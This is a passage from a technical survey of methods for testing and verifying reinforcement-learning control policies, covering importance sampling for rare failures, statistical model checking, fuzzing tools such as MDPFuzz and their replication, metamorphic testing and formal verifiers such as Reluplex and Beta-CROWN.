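Suppose that in the earlier example 0.1% of all starts, previously counted as easy, now fail every time, but the predictor gives them a failure probability of one in a million. The true failure rate is then 0.21%. The test draws one of these starts only about once in 13,000 episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes misses them all about 93% of the time and gives an estimate of around 0.11%. If it draws one, that failure has a weight of 13 and raises the estimate to about 1.4%. The estimate is still correct on average over many tests, but a single test almost always gives either about half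 the true rate or several times it.

Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid with a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random testing alongside importance sampling, and relying on the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing needed for random testing alone.

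Another safeguard is to draw a fixed share of starts from the usual distribution. If that share is half, every start is still at least half as likely as usual, so no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the test would then draw one of the overlooked starts at least once every 2,000 episodes on average.

Weighted outcomes are no longer just 0 or 1, so the exact binomial bound doesn't apply to them. Dietrich and colleagues derived a replacement. With confidence 1 − β,

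p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. If W is 2 and no episode fails, the 95% bound is about 17/n, much weaker than the 3/n from random testing. Importance sampling gives a tighter bound only when it finds failures and their weights are small enough to keep V low. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound.

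Weights become harder to control when a test changes the conditions at every step. The weight of an episode is then the product of all its step weights, so 100 steps with a weight of 1.1 each give an episode weight of almost 14,000. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test a PPO policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, on varied terrain in MuJoCo. It estimated 3.58 failures per 10,000 episodes, or about one in 2,800.

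He and colleagues also tested a robot arm that picks up a banana. Their 50 weighted trials carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, as measured by the effective sample size. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% after they improved the policy, but both figures are very uncertain because they are based on so little information.

### Deep statistical model checking

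All these methods estimate how often a policy fails, but not how often a better policy would have failed in the same conditions. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) shows how to measure both when the task has a formal model. The model is a Markov decision process that specifies every state, action and transition probability in a language that verification programs can read.

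At each choice of action in the model, the program passes the current state to the network and carries out the action the network selects. Only the transitions between states are then random, so the program can simulate many episodes to estimate the probability of any specified outcome. If the network selects an action that isn't allowed in the current state, the episode counts as stalled. A separate program works through every state without the network to calculate the best probability any policy could achieve. The difference between the two results is the part of the failure rate that a better policy could avoid.

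Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a grid-based driving game in which a car must reach the goal without hitting a wall. At each step, the policy chooses one of nine changes to the car's velocity. On a slippery track, the chosen change fails to take effect 20% of the time. The policies were small networks trained with deep Q-learning (DQN). The team tested them from a standstill in every cell of the track, running enough episodes to estimate each probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

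On one of the three tracks, the policy crashed less than 10% of the time from most starting cells. On the other two, it crashed more than half the time from large parts of the track. The chance of a failed action was then raised to 50% on one of these harder tracks. The policy matched the best possible probability of reaching the goal only when it started near the goal. From much of the rest of the track, it fell considerably short of that probability, so the higher chance of failed actions did not fully explain its poor results.

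The maps also showed problems that were not visible in the average returns. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one policy's average return and overall chance of reaching the goal rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25% when it started from one area near the start of the track. Another policy, trained only from the starting line, never used the upper part of a ring-shaped track. It had happened to find the lower route first and kept using it.

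The number of episodes needed from each cell barely changed as the grid became finer, even when the model had almost 150 million states. That number depends mainly on the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure. The variance is largest when half the episodes fail, so very good and very bad policies were quicker to test than mediocre ones. Because every cell had to be tested, the scaling experiments still took 158,377 hours of processing time.

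The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on a track with hundreds of cells, dozens of estimates could be off by more than 0.01. The precision is also too low for rare failures like the humanoid's.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that the method needs no access to the network's weights but needs a formal model that a computer can run. Most popular simulators, including MuJoCo and Atari, don't come with one. The PyDSMC package removes this requirement by running episodes directly in the simulator, but without a formal model it can't calculate the best possible result for comparison.

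### Verification during training

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (August 2026), Curcio, Cao and Caccamo made statistical tests part of training. They used an evolution strategy to train policies for a cart-pole and a quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone. Each policy had to stay within limits on position, speed and angle, and earn a minimum return.

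Training begins with a small region of starting states. Once the policy can handle a set of training examples, the program tests it on new random starts from that region. If the policy fails on any, the program adds them to the training examples and continues training. If it passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the process. A pass means 99% confidence that the policy fails from at most 1% of starts in the region, which requires 459 successes in a row by the formula for clean episodes.

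Curcio and colleagues compared these policies with SAC, which they trained under varied physical conditions. SAC's average return had levelled off, as it normally does when training succeeds, but the policy broke the limits in 13.66% of cart-pole episodes and 8.58% of quadrotor episodes. These figures include broken speed limits, which are less serious than falls, so they are not crash rates. But some cart-pole episodes did go badly wrong, with returns as low as 7.62, compared with a low of 452.55 for the evolved policy. Three versions of SAC with added safety measures also failed the test on both tasks, and one of them broke the quadrotor's limits 47.62% of the time.

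The 99% confidence applies to a single test, and training may involve many. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. A final test on new starts, after all training and selection have finished, would avoid this problem.

### The distribution of starts and the simulator

All of these bounds rely on the starting states having the same distribution in use as in the test. When Curcio and colleagues started the SAC policies in the larger regions that their own policies had learned to handle, the share of episodes that broke the limits rose from 13.66% to 20.20% for the cart-pole and from 8.58% to 18.69% for the quadrotor.

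A bound on the failure probability can be adjusted for a limited change in the distribution of starting states. If no start is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times the original bound. For example, a 1% bound becomes 10% if some difficult starts are up to ten times as common. The bound gives no information about starts that the test could never draw. Importance sampling doesn't correct for a difference between the assumed distribution and the one in use, because its weights convert the results back to the distribution that the tester assumed.

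The bounds also assume the simulator correctly predicts whether an episode will fail. If it is wrong in a fraction d of cases, the real failure probability could be as high as p + d. For the humanoid that failed once in 110,000 simulated episodes, even a 0.1% simulator error rate means the real failure rate could be about 100 times the simulated one.

Curcio and colleagues flew two quadrotor policies that had passed the test for the first, smallest region through a series of waypoints in a more detailed simulator. Neither finished the course, and one crashed. The change of simulator may not have been the only cause, because the flight may also have taken the policies outside the region where they had been tested.

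The policies from the end of training completed the course in the more detailed simulator and on a real quadrotor, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. These flights are good evidence that the policies work outside the original simulator, but they were far too few to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300 real flights without a failure, and matching the 99% confidence of the simulated test would take 459.

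## Searching for faults by automated testing

To repair a policy, developers need specific episodes in which it failed, preferably for different reasons. A failure rate alone is of little help. Software engineers have long used automated tools to find inputs that crash a program, and researchers have adapted several of these tools to trained policies. For a policy, the input is usually a starting state, and the aim is to find failures in fewer episodes than random testing would take.

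### When a failure is a fault

A search that favours difficult starts may reach some that no policy could survive. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) give the examples of traffic that makes a crash unavoidable and a two-legged robot that can no longer keep its balance. To exclude such cases, let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from there. The state exposes a fault if

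P(π, s) > P*(s).

Calculating P* means solving the task, which is rarely practical without a small formal model like the one for the Racetrack game. Testers therefore need a test oracle (a way to judge a test's outcome) that takes less computation. If another policy succeeds from the same start, as the stranger did in the relay tests, the failure was avoidable. Lin and colleagues trained separate policies to confirm this for the failures they found. If the second policy also fails, the result is inconclusive, because success from that start may be impossible or the two policies may share a weakness.

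### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's results on related inputs are consistent, so it needs neither a second policy nor a known right answer. Mazouni and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two numbers. It must return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), so a mismatch reveals an error even if the tester doesn't know the sum. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool for policies, points out that passing the check is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a program that always returned zero would pass.

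For policies, Eniser and colleagues use pairs of states in which one is easier than the other. A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy that starts from s, some policy can start from t and succeed under all the same random events. In their highway game, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road, and removing some of the other cars relaxes the state. Any series of driving decisions that avoids a crash in heavy traffic also avoids one when some of those cars are gone. If the tested policy nevertheless crashes more often from the easier state, then

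P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t).

The left-hand inequality is the test result, the middle one follows from the definition of P*, and the right-hand one holds because t is at least as easy as s. The policy therefore fails from t more often than necessary.

Eniser and colleagues built this check into a tool that collects varied states by random walks and compares each with up to 500 slightly harder or easier versions. The changes have to be small because large ones seldom expose a fault. For example, a policy that copes with heavy traffic will seldom crash on an almost empty road. In three simple games, the tool found thousands of distinct faults in well-trained policies.

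Random events complicate the comparison. The tool can hold them constant and run one episode from each state, which is fast, but the policy may then fail because a decision that was right on average turned out badly in that episode. Estimating both failure probabilities from many episodes avoids this problem but takes much longer. Even then, some of the 500 comparisons may suggest a fault by chance.

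It can also be hard to tell which state is easier. Setting a cart-pole's pole upright, for example, makes it harder to save if it was leaning left and swinging right, because the lean and the swing had partly cancelled out. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) derives pairs of easier and harder states automatically for planning problems with a formal description. Its checks found faults much faster than the existing alternative, which searches for a better plan. No check of this kind can catch a policy that does equally badly from both states.

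### How MDPFuzz works

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, applies it to policies without using their weights. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a set of random starting states, called seeds, and run the policy from each. Run it again from a slightly shifted copy of each seed. The absolute difference between the two returns is the seed's sensitivity.
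2. Estimate how familiar each episode's sequence of states is, using a density model fitted to earlier episodes. Store the seeds in a pool with their returns, sensitivities and densities.
3. Pick a seed from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alter it slightly at random. This alteration is called a mutation.
4. Run the policy from the mutated seed. If the episode fails, save the seed as a result.
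5. If the episode succeeds, add the mutated seed to the pool if its return was lower than its parent's or its sequence of states was unfamiliar. Then return to step 3.

The density of a sequence s₀, s₁, … is

d = p(s₀) ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ),

where each ratio is the estimated density of the next state given the current one. Two Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, supply the estimates for single states and for pairs of successive states. MDPFuzz updates them as it meets unfamiliar sequences.

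The return therefore guides the search through both the sensitivities and the preference for mutations that lower it. The density model is meant to stop the search from exploring the same behaviour repeatedly. Pang and colleagues reported that it helped MDPFuzz find more failures.

### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. For one task, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. For another, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. After correcting the errors, they ran MDPFuzz and a simpler version without the density model for the same amount of time. The simpler version found more failures in three of the four original tasks.

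They then rewrote both versions from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per method. Both versions found more failures than random testing on six tasks. The simpler version always found at least as many failures as the full one, with 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. Trying 20 combinations of settings for the density model did not change the conclusion. On most tasks, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating densities than running the policy.

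On the seventh task, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. The policy came from Stable-Baselines3's public collection and failed from only about 0.5% of starts. A test of four million evenly spaced starts showed that these failures were clearly clustered. Mazouni and Gotlieb had suspected an even spread, which would have given a search no pattern to use. They did not find out why the fuzzers failed to exploit the clusters.

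### Other ways to guide a search

Newer methods replace the density model or the return with other signals:

- Failure predictors learn from labelled examples of passed and failed episodes. STARLA, the method in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, converts each episode into a binary code based on the policy's return estimates and predicts from it whether the episode will fail. A genetic algorithm then recombines and mutates the most promising episodes. Indago predicts failure from the environment's initial configuration, much like the predictor of Uesato and colleagues.
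- CureFuzz measures curiosity. It trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the states seen so far. The imitation is poor in unfamiliar states, so a large error marks a new kind of episode.
- A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, can learn to produce starting states. Further training steers it towards starts whose episodes end in unfamiliar states.
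- Quality-diversity search sorts episodes by the kind of behaviour they contain and looks for low returns within each kind.

In July 2026, Lin and colleagues published Prior Random Testing, which chooses starting states without using the policy's behaviour. It selects states far from all past tests and favours those where the task itself looks hardest. To pick a state, it finds the widest untested gap in any one coordinate and chooses a value in that gap. It then keeps only the past tests with similar values of that coordinate and repeats the process for the next coordinate.

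This procedure tends to choose tests near the edges of the permitted range. On a line from 0 to 1 with past tests at 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint between them is 0.25 from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so the next test falls near 0. This is useful in cart-pole, where the hardest starts are far from balance. In Mountain Car, the tester expects the hardest start to be at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so they adjust the procedure to favour the middle of the range instead.

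Lin and colleagues counted the tests each method needed to find a first failure and averaged the counts over 20 searches. Their policies failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests.

| Method | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
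| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

Random testing beat all four older methods on cart-pole and Lunar Lander. In cart-pole, all successes have the same return, so returns can't guide a search toward failures. In Lunar Lander, many safe landings in the middle of the range also have low returns, which leads the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low returns surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found the failures quickly.

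MDPFuzz's figure of 96, however, excludes its preparation. Lin and colleagues first gave it 2,000 random starts from which the policy succeeded. At a rate of 56 failures in 100,000, 2,000 random tests would include at least one failure about two times in three, so a tester would often have found a failure before the search began.

Prior Random Testing's lead depends on a good guess about where failures lie. In Mountain Car, the failures were some distance from the expected location, which slowed the method down. On the humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search could be due to chance. Random testing was also unlucky there, since finding a failure in a policy that fails 112 times in 100,000 should take about 893 tests on average, not 1,261.

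### Six methods with twelve hours each

Finding one failure quickly is a different task from finding many. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compared five search methods with random testing on three policies. Each method had 12 hours per policy, and every run was repeated five times. The policies were a DQN policy for Mountain Car, a TQC policy for BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and a PPO policy for CARLA. In random testing, they failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively.

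Kang and colleagues counted a failure as a fault only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start. The percentages in the table are the share of all tests that found a fault.

| Method | Mountain Car | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
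| Diffusion model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |

A version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication found the most faults on every task. On Mountain Car it led random testing by only 2%, and on CARLA its results varied so much between runs that the size of its lead is uncertain.

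Speed explains much of the ranking. Random testing ran 444,764 BipedalWalker episodes in 12 hours, while SeqDivFuzz, which compares each episode with earlier ones and stops it if it looks too similar, ran 7,413. Quality-diversity search ran fewer episodes than MDPFuzz but found a fault in a larger share of them, so it could be the better choice for BipedalWalker if only a few episodes could be run, for instance on a real robot.

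CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 faults on BipedalWalker in every run, the same as the number of seeds it started with. It discards seeds as it goes and ran out of them within eight hours, so its total probably reflects the discarding of seeds more than the policy.

### Testing a policy against a challenger

A policy can also perform worse than necessary without failing. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) presents Delta, which looks for such cases by differential testing, a method that compares two programs on the same inputs. Delta first runs CureFuzz on the policy for two hours and records every episode. It then trains a second policy, the challenger, on these recordings alone, using an offline algorithm that keeps to actions similar to the recorded ones. For another two hours, it mutates starting states, runs both policies from each, and reports a "bug" whenever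 the challenger earns a higher return.

The tested agents were double DQN policies for the three classic control tasks and SAC policies for the hopper and walker. For comparison, He and colleagues ran three existing search methods with the same challenger and time limit. The table gives the average number of starts from which the challenger did better.

| Task | Delta | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion model |
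|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 106 | 54 | 72 | 61 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 1,854 | 1,959 | 740 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 3,869 | 2,557 | 1,851 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 674 | 815 | 1,261 |
| Walker | 1,543 | 599 | 839 | 1,150 |

Delta did best on all five tasks, but it was also the only method whose search favoured starts where the challenger had the advantage. The others were designed to look for crashes. Most of the "bugs" counted need not involve a failure, since any difference in return is enough. In Mountain Car, for example, a policy that reaches the flag one step later than the challenger counts as having a bug.

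The comparison is sound in a deterministic environment, because the challenger's higher return proves that a better result was possible. For a hopper in random wind, He and colleagues ran each policy five times from every start and reported a bug if a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.05. Under this rule, two equally good policies would produce a false report from up to one start in 20, and a long search covers many starts. Delta reported 88 bugs on this task, compared with 25 to 32 for the other methods, and an unknown share of them may be false.

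### Changing the scene for a robot arm

A robot arm that works from camera images can be as sensitive to the colour of the table as to its own starting position. In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained a PPO agent to choose changes to a simulated scene, such as a red table or a green cube, that make a frozen manipulation policy fail. The agent earns 1,000 points if the policy fails and loses a small amount if the policy succeeds. It changes the scene only before the policy starts acting, unlike the adversaries that push a robot at every step. The tested policies had learned from recorded data, and many failed after small visual changes.

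Sagar and Senanayake treat the trained agent's probability of choosing each change as the probability that the change causes a failure. These probabilities always add up to 1, so they can rank the changes but cannot serve as failure rates. If a policy fails under all 20 possible changes, each change would get about 5%, but each might also get about 5% if the policy never fails.

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, can also search for changes that nobody has listed. It trains a network on a limited set of labelled runs to place scenes with similar outcomes close together, then searches the resulting space without running the robot. It assigns each imagined scene the outcome of the nearest known one, so the weaknesses it suggests are predictions until someone tests them. In simulation and on a real arm, it found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods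 that use a vision-language model to identify failures.

### How many weaknesses is a thousand faults?

The number of faults a method finds depends heavily on how separate faults are defined. Kang and colleagues counted two failures as different if either the starting state or the trajectory differed, even if the starting states differed by only a millionth. When they grouped failures by the policy's behaviour, the 11,945 faults that MDPFuzz found on BipedalWalker formed about 13 clusters, while the 8,026 found by random testing formed about 16. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most faults, 291, but they formed only two clusters, while SeqDivFuzz's 77 faults formed about eight. Two is probably the lowest number of clusters the grouping method can return, so MDPFuzz's 291 faults may all come from one weakness.

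The number of clusters depends partly on the level of similarity researchers choose. When He and colleagues grouped their results at three levels, the 3,752 Mountain Car cases formed three or four patterns at every level, but the cart-pole cases formed about 100, 25 or 4 depending on the level. The walker cases formed 445 patterns even at the loosest level.

Repairing the policy is a more practical test of what the faults have in common. Kang and colleagues trained the BipedalWalker policy further on the faults from each method, then searched again. After training on the faults from quality-diversity search, the same search found 41.5% fewer faults. But MDPFuzz found 31% more, and the failure rate over 1,000 random starts rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. Most of the repaired policy's failures came from starts that the original policy had handled. Only training on the faults from SeqDivFuzz, which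 had found the fewest, reduced the number of faults found by each of the six methods, by between 2% and 80%.

Retesting only the known failures can make a repair look better than it is. He et al. repaired their hopper policy by training it on episodes in which it had failed. Of the 154 failures that CureFuzz had originally found, 40 remained, a reduction of 74%. But a new CureFuzz search of the repaired policy found 106 failures, only 31% fewer than the first search. On cart-pole, a new search after the repair found no failures.

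A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a policy has none, because it may have tested the wrong starts. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the diffusion model produced many Mountain Car starts outside the permitted range, and the researchers moved these to the edge of the range, far from the failures in the middle. In 19 of 20 searches, the model found no failures in 100,000 tests, whereas the same number of random tests had found 56. If the random tests had found none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 3 in 100,000 starts. A guided search supports no such bound because it doesn't choose its starts at random.

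## Formal verification of single decisions

Unlike testing, formal verification can prove that a policy never chooses a forbidden action for any input in a set, even if the set is infinite. The simplest form examines one decision at a time. It needs the network's weights but no simulator, because it does not model how the policy reached an input or what happens after the action.

### A box of inputs and a forbidden action

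A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of outputs that should never occur. The verifier checks whether any input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. X is usually a box, meaning that each input number has its own lower and upper limit.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) posed such queries for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy receives seven distances from a laser scanner, plus the direction and distance of the target. The network scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. In one query, the distance straight ahead is between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, while the other six are between 0.2 and 1 metre, which leaves room to turn. The target can be in any direction. The forbidden output is one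 in which "forward" has the highest score.

In this field, "SAT" (satisfiable) means that a forbidden output is possible, and "UNSAT" means that it is not, so SAT is the bad result. With a SAT result, the verifier also returns a counterexample, an input that produces the forbidden output.

Robustness to sensor errors can be stated in the same form. X contains every observation within a distance ε of a given observation, and Y contains every action except the one the policy takes at the given observation. An adversarial attack also searches X for a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

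### Exact solving

Most of these methods were first developed for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes relu(z) = max(0, z), so it passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. If the active units (those receiving a positive number) were known in advance, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a standard linear programming solver could settle the query quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. The Turtlebot network has only 32 units, yet they allow up to about 4.3 billion combinations.

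Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to skip most of these combinations. Their algorithm extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, and treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as two separate variables:

1. Start with values that satisfy the network's linear equations, even if some lie outside their limits or break the ReLU rule.
2. Adjust the values until all of them lie within their limits.
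3. Find a unit whose output does not match its input, and change one of the two. If this pushes another value outside its limits, return to step 2.
4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive.
5. Stop with a counterexample if all the values fit together, or with a proof if every case leads to a contradiction.

The algorithm also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit must be active or must be inactive. After the algorithm had split about a tenth of the units, the tighter limits frequently determined the states of all the others.

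Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks map observations to actions as a learned policy does, although their developers built them to replace a two-gigabyte lookup table and did not train them by trial and error. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries in 2 to 93 seconds. The best general-purpose solver in the comparison solved three of the eight within four hours.

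Reluplex also proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in a set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. A much harder property took about 110 hours in total to prove for 41 networks, and the algorithm ran out of time on the remaining four. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case.

Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used, began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes its current version.

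### Bounds and splitting

Another approach takes less computation and calculates limits on the output without finding it exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes the simplest version, which passes an interval through the network layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the lower limit is the sum of the smallest possible values of each term, and the upper limit is the sum of the largest. For a ReLU unit, the limits are the function's values at the two ends of the interval.

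Suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 2 and computes y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), and safety requires y to be at least 0. In a real policy, y could be the best permitted action's score minus the forbidden action's score. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

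The true range is only 0 to 1, because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The calculated range is an over-approximation: it contains every possible output and also some impossible ones. It reaches −1 by combining the first unit's output at x = 0 with the second unit's output at x = 2, although x cannot be both at once. Such a calculation has three possible outcomes:

- If the lower limit is 0 or more, every input in the box is safe.
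- If the upper limit is below 0, every input in the box is unsafe.
- If the range extends to both sides of 0, the query is undecided, because the negative values may be impossible ones.

The example is undecided, so the verifier splits the box at x = 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. For x from 1 to 2, the first unit's output lies between 1 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. Neither range goes below 0, which proves the whole box safe. Splitting at 0.5 would have taken longer, because the piece from 0.5 to 2 has a lower limit of −0.5 and the verifier would have to split it again.

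Modern verifiers need fewer splits because they carry linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain numbers. This preserves some of the information about which quantities rise and fall together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build on a method called CROWN that works this way. If a ReLU unit receives a number z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

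αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the first unit simply passes on x, since x is never negative. The second has z = x − 1, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most x/2. Therefore y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative in the box, and the proof needs no split at all. The choice of α affects the upper limit on y. With α = 0 the limit is 2, and with α = 1 it is x − (x − 1) = 1, the true maximum. Verifiers adjust α automatically to get the tightest limits.

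Larger networks still need splits, and the verifier can divide either the input box or the behaviour of a single unit into an active and an inactive case. Earlier bound calculations could not make full use of a condition such as a unit being active, while linear programming could but was slow. Beta-CROWN adds a multiple, β, of each such condition to the bound. Any β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so the program can quickly search for a good β on a graphics processor. On a common image-classification benchmark, Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than splitting with linear programming.

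### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but not complete, since they can leave a query undecided. Adding splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. In practice, a complete verifier may still run out of time.

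The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues note that rounding errors could make it unsound. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network on them, but a wrong proof of safety is much harder to spot.

The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if they could reproduce its counterexample by running the network. Of the seven ranked tools, α,β-CROWN, which combines Beta-CROWN with several related methods, came first, and NeuralSAT, which adapts techniques from logic solvers, came second.

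Bound propagation also seems to suit reinforcement learning policies. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared verifiers on small policies for tasks including cart-pole and Lunar Lander. Bound-propagation tools consistently outpaced exact solvers as the number of queries grew.

### 780 policies for one robot

Amir and colleagues used verification to choose between policies that looked equally good. They trained Turtlebot policies with double DQN, PPO and Reinforce, a simple older algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. For each algorithm they used 52 random seeds and saved five checkpoints per seed, which gave 780 policies. Every policy they kept had reached its target in at least 96% of training episodes. To make verification faster, they used hidden layers of 16 units, which performed about as well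 as the 64-unit layers in earlier work on the same task.

They checked six properties of each policy. Three concern collisions with an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, when the robot could have turned. The other three concern endless turning on the spot, which keeps the robot from reaching its target. To check for these loops, Marabou examines 2 or 12 copies of the network at once. This is feasible because each turn is 30°, the angle between neighbouring laser beams, so a turn shifts each reading by one place. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property.

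| Violation | Double DQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives at an obstacle ahead on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternates between right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Turns left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Turns right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

The collision queries usually took seconds. The last two rows are undercounts, because about 29% of the queries about full circles had no answer after 12 hours.

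Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues then repeated a query at different distances to narrow down how close an obstacle straight ahead could be before each of these two policies would not drive forward. The first would move forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres away, while the second never did so within 0.88 metres. The second policy would tend to take longer routes and might never reach a target close to a wall, so the first was the better choice, although this could not be seen from the training success rates.

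Verification also showed that policies can lose a good property during training. Amir and colleagues looked for cases where one checkpoint provably never turned in endless circles but a later checkpoint from the same run did. They found 21 such cases for double DQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

A standard gradient attack found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found. The attack started from one point per query, the centre of the box, and might have found more violations with several starting points.

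A policy proved safe in this study might still drive at an obstacle, because Amir and colleagues counted a collision violation only if "forward" outscored both turns by a set margin. They chose a margin larger than the gap between the top two scores in 75% of each algorithm's ordinary decisions. This limitation does not affect the violations the method found, and tests on a real Turtlebot confirmed that policies it had rejected behaved badly.

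### Mapping all the unsafe inputs

When nearly every policy fails a yes-or-no check, the result says little about how they differ. One policy may be unsafe only in a tiny region around the counterexample, and another across half the box. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore set the task of finding all the inputs of one kind, safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones form the set

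Γ = {x in X : f(x) is in Y}.

Suppose safety in the small example required y to be at least 0.5. A yes-or-no verifier would return one counterexample, such as x = 0.2. Enumeration would return every x from 0 up to 0.5, which is a quarter of the box.

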